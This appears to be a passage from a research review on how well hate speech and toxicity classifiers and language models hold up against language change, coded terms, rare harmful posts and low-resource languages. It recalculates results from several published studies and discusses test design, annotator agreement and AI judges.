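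In an early study of hate speech by Florio and colleagues (2020), classifiers lost more than 10–15% of their macro-F1 on posts far in time from the training data, according to Franzese and colleagues. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises two related results. Lukes and Søgaard (2018) found that some words switch between positive and negative over time, which makes older sentiment classifiers less accurate. Stepanova and Ross (2023) found that models did worse on later data than on a random split, with most of the loss in the rarer classes. Harmful posts are normally the rare class in moderation, so overall accuracy could hide much of the decline.

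The difference between a classifier's scores on old and new tweets can easily overstate the effect of time. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,000 labelled Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. A Llama 3 model trained on a different set of tweets, from 2020 to early 2023, had a macro-F1 of 88.4 on the tweets from 2022 and 57.9 on those from 2013. GPT-5, which received no training on either dataset, had a similar gap, scoring 90.6 and 59.9. A second Llama 3 model, trained on tweets from all ten years, scored 90.3 and 64.0.

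The 2013 tweets were therefore hard for every model, including one that had trained on tweets from that year. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets used a more varied vocabulary, which may be part of the reason. Comparing the two Llama models gives a better estimate of how much the mismatch in time lowered scores. The model trained on all years was ahead by about 9 points on average on the tweets from 2013 to 2015, but about 1 point behind on those from 2020 to 2022. The mismatch therefore probably lowered scores by closer to 10 points than 30. The test also used recent training data to classify old tweets, whereas a deployed classifier is trained on older data and has to classify new posts.

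### Twenty models on posts from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, open models such as FLAN-T5 and mT0, and two moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. The language models received an instruction to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic", with no examples.

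GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on old associations. Their example is "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that has also become a political insult.

There is a simpler explanation for most of the decline, which is that the share of hateful posts in the dataset fell. The published scores make it possible to estimate that share. The smallest FLAN-T5 model never labelled a post hateful, so its recall on harmless posts was 100% and its precision was simply q, the share of posts that were harmless:

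F1 on harmless posts = 2q / (1 + q)

This F1 rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts, q, rose from about 50% to 71%. We can then use q and GPT-4o's two F1 scores to estimate its recall and the share of harmless posts it flagged by mistake.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
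| Hateful share of posts (%, estimated) | 50 | 38 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| GPT-4o's recall (%, estimated) | 81 | 88 | 87 | 81 | 85 | 81 |
| Harmless posts GPT-4o flagged (%, estimated) | 31 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 37 | 36 |

GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. It flagged slightly more of the harmless ones, but the 2017 scores appear to be based on only 120 posts, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if neither rate had changed, the fall in the prevalence of hateful posts would have lowered the F1 from 0.76 to 0.63.

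Di Bonaventura and colleagues illustrate the decline with mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. But the same calculation gives a recall of about 49% in both years. FLAN-T5-xl did get somewhat worse, with recall falling from about 74% to 66%.

GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so none of these posts was newer than that data. GPT-3.5 is closer to a real test of ageing because its training data ends in September 2021. Its estimated recall was 87% on posts from 2017 and 93% on posts from 2022, and it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts from both years.

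Other differences between the years are harder to rule out. The topics may have changed, or annotators may have found some years' posts harder to judge. The models are also old, and the posts are all in English. This experiment provides little evidence that classifiers lose accuracy as language changes, though they may well do so.

### Swapping a familiar word for a new one

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids changes in topic by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in a single expression. One sentence uses a familiar word or phrase, and the other replaces it with an expression that became current between 2020 and 2023, such as "long covid" or "doomscrolling". The meaning stays the same, so the label should too. The researchers counted how often it changed:

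label-flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(s₁) ≠ ŷ(s₂)]

N is the number of pairs, s₁ is the original sentence, s₂ is the version with the new word, and ŷ is the label the model gives. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a classifier judges four pairs of sentences. It labels both sentences harmless in the first pair and both hateful in the second. In the third pair, the new word changes the label from hateful to harmless, and in the fourth, from harmless to hateful. Two of the four pairs flip, so the label-flip rate is 50%. Counting the hateful labels wouldn't reveal these flips, because there are two in each version.

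Across 341 pairs, six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time. FLAN-T5-large had the highest rate at 16.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 at 14.9%. GPT-4o's rate was 9.4% and Perspective's was 2.9%. A low rate isn't always good. The Moderation API's rate was zero only because it gave every sentence the same label.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't report how often the models change their label when an ordinary synonym replaces a word, so some of these changes may come from a general sensitivity to wording. If unfamiliar words were the main cause, we would also expect more changes for words that appeared after a model's training data ends. But GPT-3.5 changed its label for 12.4% of the pairs with words from 2020, 21.8% for 2021 and 12.4% for 2022, even though most of the 2022 words must be newer than its training data.

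The new words were general vocabulary, not hate terms, and the classifier's decision could flip in either direction. The experiment shows that a harmless change of vocabulary can alter a moderation decision, but it doesn't measure how often a newly coined slur gets past the classifier.

### Fixed benchmarks and adversarial training

If language change affects models unequally, the model with the best score on an old benchmark may be the wrong one for a developer to choose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that this risk is real. They compared how 20 models ranked on four fixed benchmarks with how they ranked in the two experiments, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The eight published correlations range from −0.31 to 0.19.

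Even at face value, these figures are weak evidence. With only 20 models, the uncertainty is large, and all eight confidence intervals include zero. For the HateCheck benchmark and the first experiment, for example, the correlation is −0.27, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.13.

The calculation also seems to contain an error. Ranking the models by the F1 scores the paper prints for every test gives correlations with the fixed benchmarks of 0.66 to 0.75 for the first experiment and 0.57 to 0.68 for the second, which are quite different from the published figures. The published correlation between two of the fixed benchmarks, HateCheck and Dynabench, is 0.39, but the printed scores give 0.93. So models that did well on the fixed benchmarks generally did well in the new experiments too.

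The clearest exceptions were models trained adversarially. In this method, people write texts that fool the current classifier, developers train the next version on those texts, and the process repeats. The version from the fourth round ranked first among the 20 models on HateCheck but ninth in the experiment on posts from 2017 to 2022.

Extra rounds of this training didn't help with either kind of change. The average F1 over the six years was 0.60 after the first round, 0.55 after the second, 0.56 after the third, and 0.59 after the fourth. The label-flip rate rose from 3.5% after the first round to 6.5% after the fourth. This may be because texts written to defeat a particular classifier differ from the posts people write a few years later, though the experiment doesn't test this.

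### Newer models on newly coined terms

More direct evidence comes from Chinese. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 expressions that look harmless but have acquired an insulting, sexual, criminal or politically sensitive meaning. For example, "Android" can mean a low-status person, and "failed art student" alludes to Hitler. The test set has 490 toxic and 134 harmless sentences, all containing new terms. A second set contains ordinary abuse and harmless text without such terms.

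| System | New terms: recall (%) | New terms: F1 | Ordinary abuse: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perspective API | 5.9 | 11.1 | 59.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud, user content | 26.3 | 41.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 71.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8 | 95.3 | 91.0 |

GPT-4o handled ordinary abuse well but missed 44% of the toxic sentences with new terms, so the terms themselves seem to have caused the misses. Baidu's service flagged nothing in either set, so its result doesn't show whether new words are a particular problem for it. Gemini 3 Flash caught nearly all the toxic sentences with new terms. It was also right about roughly 97% of the harmless sentences, so its high recall didn't come from flagging everything.

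Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement from older to newer models to more recent knowledge. Newer models are also more capable in general, so the ranking alone can't separate the two causes. A comparison within one model is more convincing. They sorted the terms into those familiar and unfamiliar to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with training data up to October 2023. It caught 71% of the toxic sentences with familiar terms and 52% of those with unfamiliar ones. One unfamiliar term, "spring mountain philosophy", came from a television gala in February 2024 and is used to mock people who scheme at the expense of a group. The model gave it an invented meaning and classified a sentence containing it as safe.

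Gemini's recall of 92% probably overstates how well it would do on real extremist codes. The list includes only terms whose toxic meaning appeared in the top Google results, which excludes codes that only insiders understand. Qwen3-Max also wrote example sentences for the terms, and the researchers took toxic training samples, and apparently the test sentences, from these. A sentence written to illustrate an insult is probably clearer than a post written to hide one.

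Researchers can invent slang to test models on terms whose slang meaning cannot be in their training data. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same words without referring to opioids, and replaced each slang term with the name of a Pokémon. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the tweets about opioids. On average, the models found 59% of them, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids.

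So the rest of a sentence can reveal a good deal about an unknown word, but the models still missed about two in five of the relevant tweets. They also had an advantage over a general safety classifier, because they were prompted to look for opioids. Drug slang may also be easier to guess than hateful slang, because people who write about a drug often mention doses, withdrawal or dealers. The invented complaint about too many "pigeons" in town contains no such clue.

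Known terms with two meanings were easier. Carpenter and colleagues gave the same models every tweet containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a cosmetics brand, from a large sample. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, while the best word list scored 0.13. For "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, the models scored between 0.54 and 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the best list. Language models can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity when an old word has an extra meaning, provided they know that meaning and someone tells them which word to check.

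### Knowing a term and noticing it

A classifier normally has to detect from the post alone that a word may have a second meaning. Asking a model to define a coded term tests a different ability, and the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn et al., 2023) tested GPT-3 on 340 dog whistles, as coded terms are often called in politics. The hidden meaning appeared in 8.5% of answers when the prompt gave only the term, and in 54.3% when the prompt also defined "dog whistle" and asked what the term "secretly" means. GPT-3 could evidently produce many of the hidden meanings but seldom did so without a hint. Its answers were right more often for terms from formal politics (56%) than for internet terms (29%), which are closer to the vocabulary that platforms moderate.

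Examples of use can help a model define slang more than hints can. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 to define insiders' terms from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels, and experts checked its answers. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model received only the term and a general description of in-group language, compared with 90.3% when it received full instructions and ten posts containing the term. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for queer slang, which models defined worst from the word alone and better with a sentence or a hint that the word was slang.

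When de Kock and colleagues tested how well models could identify insider words, the best F1 was 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. They point out that incels keep reusing word parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which makes their new words easier to recognise. The two scores aren't directly comparable because insider terms made up 46% of the Incels words but only 13% of the Stormfront words. Labelling every word as insider language would have scored about 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront. The best scores beat that baseline by about 17 and 41 points respectively, a larger improvement on Stormfront.

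In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. To separate detecting a dog whistle from understanding it, they had the models say whether a sentence contained one, pick out the term, and define it. The table gives F1 scores for the models and for 62 crowdworkers, who chose terms and definitions from a list.

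| | Is there a dog whistle? | Which term is it? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.7 | 48.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 87.4 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Gemini, with examples | 88.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

The models were much better at flagging a problematic sentence than at identifying the term responsible. They often picked a different provocative phrase with no coded meaning. A model that reacts to the provocative phrase will miss the same coded term in a calmer sentence, so the first column probably overstates how well these models recognise dog whistles.

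Newer models still have trouble finding the exact coded expression in a post. In the English posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected in 2025 and 2026, GPT-5.4 located 48% of the coded expressions, DeepSeek V4 located 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 located 62%. The models had no description of the different kinds of coded expression.

A correct label reached for the wrong reason may be enough for blocking a post, but it can mislead people who also use the model's explanation. One of the models trained by Cui and colleagues correctly flagged a sentence containing the Chinese phrase for "ice deep underground", which sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but explained it as mocking someone's emotional coldness. A reviewer who relied on that explanation would misunderstand the post, and a moderation team that added it to its glossary would pass the mistake on.

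## Measuring performance under real conditions

Many of the scores in the previous sections come from test sets in which a large share of the texts, often about half, are harmful. On a real platform, harmful posts are a tiny minority, so a classifier that wrongly flags only a few percent of harmless posts can still produce far more wrong flags than right ones. Its precision in a published test is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a platform.

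### Why precision falls when harmful posts are rare

Suppose a classifier processes a million posts, of which 7,000 (0.7%) are hateful. If it finds 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 5,600 hateful posts and 49,650 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 10%. On a test set that is half hateful, the same classifier would have a precision of 94%.

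If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that in a second language only 0.3% of posts are hateful and the classifier finds half of them, with the same false alarm rate.

| | Right flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision in use | Precision on a half-hateful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 5,600 | 49,650 | 10% | 94% |
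| Second language | 1,500 | 49,850 | 3% | 91% |

On a test where half the posts are hateful, the classifier seems to perform almost equally well in both languages. In use, a reviewer would find one hateful post in every ten flagged posts in the first language and one in every 34 in the second.

This also shows why a single threshold for all languages can mislead the company that sets it. If the first language has ten times as many posts as the second, the combined recall is 79%, which hides the 50% recall in the second language. Reaching 10% precision in the second language at the same recall would require a false alarm rate of about 1.3%. Raising the shared threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would usually also push recall below 50%. A company has to choose a separate threshold for each language, and in some languages no threshold may be good enough.

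### A random day on Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests classifiers on tweets drawn at random from the roughly 375 million posted in 24 hours in September 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries that mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, where "offensive" covers insults and swearing that don't attack anyone for belonging to a group. The hateful share averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

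The researchers then tested publicly available hate speech classifiers, Google's Perspective API, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. The mean average precision across all models, languages and countries was 9.4%. The same kinds of models averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test specific abilities.

These three figures are less comparable than they look because average precision also depends on prevalence. Sorting texts at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts, which is about 0.7% for the tweets but much higher for tests like HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful. Much of the gap between 87.2% and 9.4% therefore comes from the rarity of hate in the tweets, and the models may be about as good at telling hateful from harmless texts in both settings. But platforms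 have to work with the real prevalence, so 9.4% is the relevant figure for moderation.

Prevalence can't explain why models rank differently on different tests. The adversarially trained model from *Hatevolution* had the highest HateCheck score of any English classifier, 98.7%, but scored 4.2% on the random English tweets. Another classifier scored only 82.2% on HateCheck but 9.0% on the tweets. *Hatevolution* also ranked the adversarially trained model much lower on real posts than on HateCheck. In Indonesian, a public classifier scored 90.2% on academic datasets, compared with 65.5% for Perspective, perhaps because it had trained on some of the same data. On random tweets, it scored 3.5% and Perspective scored 11.1%.

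With the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The large amount of English data didn't help much. English had over 590,000 labelled examples in the academic datasets but scored 10.1%, about the same as Arabic. French scored 37.7% with about 18,000 examples.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues propose that whether academic datasets cover the groups people actually attack matters more than the amount of labelled data. They compared the proportions of each type of hate in the datasets with those in real hate, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match and 0 when they have nothing in common. If 80% of real hate in a language is political and 20% is religious, but the datasets have the opposite proportions, the similarity is 0.47. Across the 12 languages and countries, this similarity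 had a correlation of 0.76 with average precision, while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with average precision. Few datasets cover political hate, although it made up 66% of hate in the German sample.

The correlation is suggestive, but it is based on 12 data points, and other differences between countries could explain it. India, for instance, had both well-matched datasets and the highest prevalence, and higher prevalence alone raises average precision.

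The most common mistake was confusing hateful and offensive tweets. On average, offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. They are also 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Academic datasets with fewer insults make this problem look smaller than it is.

### A larger sample and a newer model

HateDay covers only one day on one platform, and its Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, so the average precision of 9.1% measured on it has a margin of error of about 6 points. The language models it tested were small even by 2024 standards. They labelled each tweet only as "hateful" or "non-hateful", three times, which allows just four different scores and probably lowered their average precision. Platforms' own systems may do better, since they can use private information such as a user's history.

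Largely the same team repeated the exercise with more data in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), labelling 540,000 tweets from the same day, including 30,000 random tweets for each language and country. This time they used Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, which covers attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Average prevalence fell to 0.29%. In German, where much of the hate was political, it fell from 1.0% to about 0.25%.

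The table compares the best classifier for each language in the two studies. It leaves out general-purpose language models, which never came first in HateDay.

| Language | Average precision in HateDay (%, with 95% margin) | Average precision in the larger sample (%) | Hateful tweets in the larger sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10.2 ± 5.6 | 8 | 0.25 |
| English | 10.1 ± 3.5 | 11 | 0.19 |
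| French | 37.7 ± 6.0 | 31 | 0.60 |
| German | 19.3 ± 5.0 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 11.1 ± 5.9 | 8 | 0.12 |
| Portuguese | 14.5 ± 6.9 | 21 | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 34.1 ± 6.2 | 28 | 0.32 |
| Turkish | 6.5 ± 3.8 | 2 | 0.50 |

The broad pattern held, with averages of about 21% for the European languages and 6% for the others. The last column helps show whether a low score reflects a weak classifier or the rarity of hateful tweets. Turkish had the lowest average precision despite having one of the highest shares of hateful tweets, so detection there is poor. Perspective, the best classifier for Turkish in both studies, doesn't officially support the language. Portuguese had the lowest share of hateful tweets but scored fairly well.

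Changing the definition sharply lowered scores on Nigerian tweets. A classifier built for Nigerian tweets had scored 30.9% in HateDay, whose guidelines partly followed the definition used for the classifier's training data. Under Twitter's definition, no classifier tested on the Nigerian sample scored above 5%. As with Qwen3Guard's scores on ToxicChat and Aegis, the result depended heavily on what the annotators counted as harmful.

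The later study also tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. This may be partly because it was instructed to count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the annotators looked for incitement or direct attacks. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one with instructions that match the labels might do considerably better. But at a prevalence of 0.29%, a model with 80% recall would need a false alarm rate as low as about 0.23% for half of its flags to be right.

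### How much people would have to review

If a platform sends every flagged post to reviewers, the share of all posts that they have to read is:

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

For the first language in the invented example, this is 0.8 × 0.007 / 0.101, or about 5.5% of all posts. With the best classifiers in HateDay, reviewers would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch over 80% of the hateful ones. Reading 10% would mean 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. In Turkish, reviewers who read 10% would have caught only 40% of hateful tweets. If they had read 1%, they would have caught 20–40% in most languages and countries.

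Reviewers could prevent more harm for the same effort by starting with the posts that the most people see. In the larger sample, two thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or other interactions within ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of all interactions with hate. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues simulated a system that ranks tweets by both their hate score and their early engagement. Across the eight languages, preventing 80% of engagement with hate would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with 16.6% for finding 80% of hateful tweets.

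Both figures are based on three people checking each tweet. With one person, they fall to 2.6% and 5.5%. The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and act before more people see the post. Engagement is a better guide to some harms than to others, since a message that recruits for a terrorist group can matter even if only one person replies.

Outsiders can measure what a platform's whole moderation system achieves by checking later which posts are gone. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues did this for Twitter and found that 20.4% of hateful tweets had disappeared after five months, including those that users had deleted themselves. After adjusting for differences between tweets and accounts, they found that hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, while scams were 29 points more likely. Twitter changed owners during those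 months, which makes it harder to tell which team was responsible for the moderation, but the researchers think it was mostly the earlier one.

### Testing known weaknesses

A random sample is good for estimating error rates but may contain very few examples of a specific problem, such as people quoting a slur to condemn it. Functional tests can cover such problems directly. Each test is a group of short texts that share a correct label and check one ability. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it shouldn't. A classifier that gets both right is at least not reacting to the word "hate" alone.

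*HateCheck*, the original English suite, bases its tests on interviews with people from civil society groups and a review of research on hate speech. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten more languages, with 25 to 27 tests in each. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 test cases by hand. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) adapts 28 tests to Hindi and adds six multilingual ones, on which every model tested did very poorly.

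*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English sentence templates, and native speakers corrected the results or wrote their own. The researchers used local laws and worked with local experts to choose groups that people attack in each country, then added the groups' names to the templates. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 test cases. The team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and found no problem with the wording.

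The tested models were good at recognising threats and slurs. They did worst on counter-speech, where someone repeats a hateful statement to reject it, and had trouble with negated statements such as "I don't hate" followed by the name of a group. Before extra training, OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 in all four languages, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian, while the weakest open models scored below 60 in Tagalog and Thai. Training the open models on labelled hate speech put Gemma ahead of o3 in Thai (82.3) and Vietnamese (88.7 compared with 87.6).

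Developers can use these results to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how often the problem occurs on a platform. If counter-speech is rare, a classifier can fail every counter-speech test and still have few false alarms overall. The suites also test for hate speech, so a classifier for extremist material would need its own tests. One test could pair praise for an attack with a news report that describes the same attack.

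### Who writes the test items

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to make one for Tagalog or Hausa, but we have already seen how a mistranslated prompt can distort the results. Even a perfect translation tests only the harms that the English writers thought of, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out. *XL-SafetyBench* instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a compromise called LinguaSafe, which combines translated prompts, prompts adapted to the local culture, and prompts that people originally wrote in the language.

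Using both translated and native items helps developers diagnose a guard's failures. Translated items put the same requests in each language, so developers can compare results across languages. Native items reveal problems that a comparison based on English misses. If a guard does well on the translated items and badly on the native ones, it can process the language but may not recognize the local insults, references or ways of writing.

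Language models can also write test items, but people need to check them. For *SEAHateCheck*, a model generated 19,802 extra cases, and native speakers examined 100 in each language. On average, 72% met all the criteria. The Indonesian cases scored lowest on whether they tested the intended ability, averaging 0.47 out of 1. A developer who used such cases without checking them would often misidentify the classifier's weakness.

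### How many harmful posts a test needs

The uncertainty in a measured recall depends on the number of harmful posts in the test, not its total size. If a classifier finds 25 of 31 hateful tweets, its recall is 81%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 91%. With 400 hateful posts, the interval around a recall of 80% runs from about 76% to 84%.

Finding 400 hateful posts by random sampling means labelling about 57,000 posts if 0.7% of them are hateful, or 133,000 if 0.3% are. Finding 400 examples of violent hate speech, which made up 0.025% of tweets in the larger Twitter sample, would mean labelling 1.6 million. Terrorist propaganda in a small language could well be rarer still, which may be one reason good measurements of it are so scarce.

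Testers can save some of this work by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a classifier flags 50,000 of a million posts. Annotators label 1,000 of the flagged posts and find 100 hateful ones, which implies 5,000 among all flagged posts. They also label 10,000 of the 950,000 unflagged posts and find 14 hateful ones, which implies 1,330 among all unflagged posts. The estimated recall is 5,000 out of 6,330, or 79%. Most of the uncertainty comes from those 14 posts. If the sample had happened to include 8 or 22 instead, the estimate would have been 87% or 71%.

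This correction works only if every post had some chance of selection. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues also drew a sample in which tweets with more engagement were more likely to appear. The two thirds of hateful tweets with no early engagement could never enter that sample, so weighting cannot account for them. Tests that collect posts with a keyword list, such as ISD's, have the same problem because they exclude posts that contain none of the keywords.

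More labels don't help if the annotators disagree about what they mean. In HateDay, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are so obviously harmless that this is not very informative. Two people who each called a random 1% of tweets hateful would agree on 98% of them. Researchers therefore often report Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

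Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In the larger Twitter sample it was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. A classifier can't reliably match labels that people disagree on, so a per-language score is hard to interpret without the annotators' agreement in that language.

### Dates, versions and repeated runs

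Because new terms appear and old ones change meaning, each test result should include the dates of the posts and the version of the classifier. Old test sets are also useful to keep, because one year's posts can be harder to classify than another's. Running the old and new classifiers on both the old and new test sets shows whether a change in scores comes from the classifier or the posts, and whether the ranking of classifiers depends on the year.

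Some results will soon be impossible to repeat. Perspective was the best system in most HateDay languages, but it will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Google has also updated it periodically, so scores from 2022 and 2025 may describe different models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closure as a lesson for how researchers build and maintain their measuring tools. One precaution is to include at least one model with downloadable weights in every test, so that anyone can run the same version again years later.

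A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary, so each prompt needs several runs. If a chatbot answers a harmful request one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the problem. Testers should report both the average rate of unsafe answers and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer. The second figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it rises with the number of runs, so it is meaningful only if that number is fixed.

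### AI judges in languages they handle poorly

Reading thousands of chatbot answers in ten languages is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to decide whether each answer is safe. If this AI judge is weaker in some languages, it can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Hausa. If the judge recognises 95% of the unsafe answers in English and 60% in Hausa, the measured rates would be 9.5% and 6%, and the chatbot would look safer in Hausa.

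*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on the same material in different languages and found that their verdicts were inconsistent across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) summarises that result as an average kappa of about 0.3 for five judges over 25 languages, with lower agreement in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem. The judges are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be more consistent, but developers would need to check this.

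Researchers often don't check AI judges against human judgment in the languages they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human labels or expert opinions in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, where the judge was least likely to fail. Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages. Fifteen relied on judges from a single model family. Only four of the 33 papers were about safety or toxicity, so the figures mostly describe practices in language research generally.

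Requiring several judges to agree makes false successes less likely but real ones easier to miss. One part of *BabelSafe* used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus to judge whether a guard had identified the rule that a text broke, and counted a success only if all three agreed that it had. If each judge recognises 90% of correct answers and their errors are independent, all three will recognise only 73%. In practice their errors probably overlap, especially in a language that all three learned from the same few websites, so a unanimous verdict can still be wrong.

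For this reason, the 2026 review recommends that people who know the language check at least a small sample of the judge's decisions, and that researchers report who these people were and how often they agreed with the judge. For safety tests, the sample should include plenty of answers that the judge labeled safe, because in a low-resource language, an unsafe answer that the judge misinterpreted is most likely to be among them.

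## Training data for many languages, and translation as a substitute

A developer who finds that a classifier is weak in Hausa needs labelled Hausa examples or a way to do without them. Developers have five main options and often combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native collection | Real posts, and annotators who know the language | A labelled dataset in the language | Slow, expensive and dependent on access to platforms' data |
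| Translated training set | Labelled English examples and a translation system | Copies in other languages, with the English labels | Few local insults or topics |
| Synthetic examples | A language model and instructions | Invented posts, or AI labels for real ones | Little variety, and the model's own blind spots |
| Transfer from related languages | Labelled examples in other languages and a multilingual model | A classifier for languages it has no examples in | Poor results if the model hardly knows the language |
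| Translating each post | The post, a translation system and an English classifier | A score for the English version | Loss of slang and coded terms |

### Real posts and people who understand them

Real posts contain the insults and spellings that people actually use and the topics they discuss, but these posts are hard to get. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts for *Think Outside the Data*: six on Tamil, six on Swahili, five on Maghrebi Arabic, three on Quechua, and two at companies that build moderation tools for Indian languages.

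Academics often couldn't get the user data that experts working at platforms could get easily. One Swahili researcher said that people spread hatred during the 2007–08 Kenyan election with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By the 2022 election, they were using *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. The researcher had neither the old posts nor the recent ones needed to study the change. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted access to posts and blocked the software that researchers used to collect them. TikTok gave data access only to researchers in the US and Europe. Some experts collected posts by hand or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, which produced small, inconsistent datasets. Others stopped studying online harm in their region.

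Annotators need to understand the dialect and social context of what they label. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label content in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. A Tamil team found that people use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burqas, and recruited feminist activists, gender specialists and survivors of harassment to label such posts. The survivors also recognised messages like "you are my sweetheart" as part of wider harassment. The researcher expected that gig workers, who are usually men, would have labelled these messages harmless.

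Such expertise takes time and money. Quechua researchers relied on volunteers, so labelling took months. One Quechua linguist said that when their group contacted Google, the company proposed unpaid work. Others objected that companies train on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are a poor guide to how people insult each other online today.

These interviews are good evidence that the obstacles exist, but not of how common each one is, because the researchers recruited some participants through other participants and interviewed only a few platform employees.

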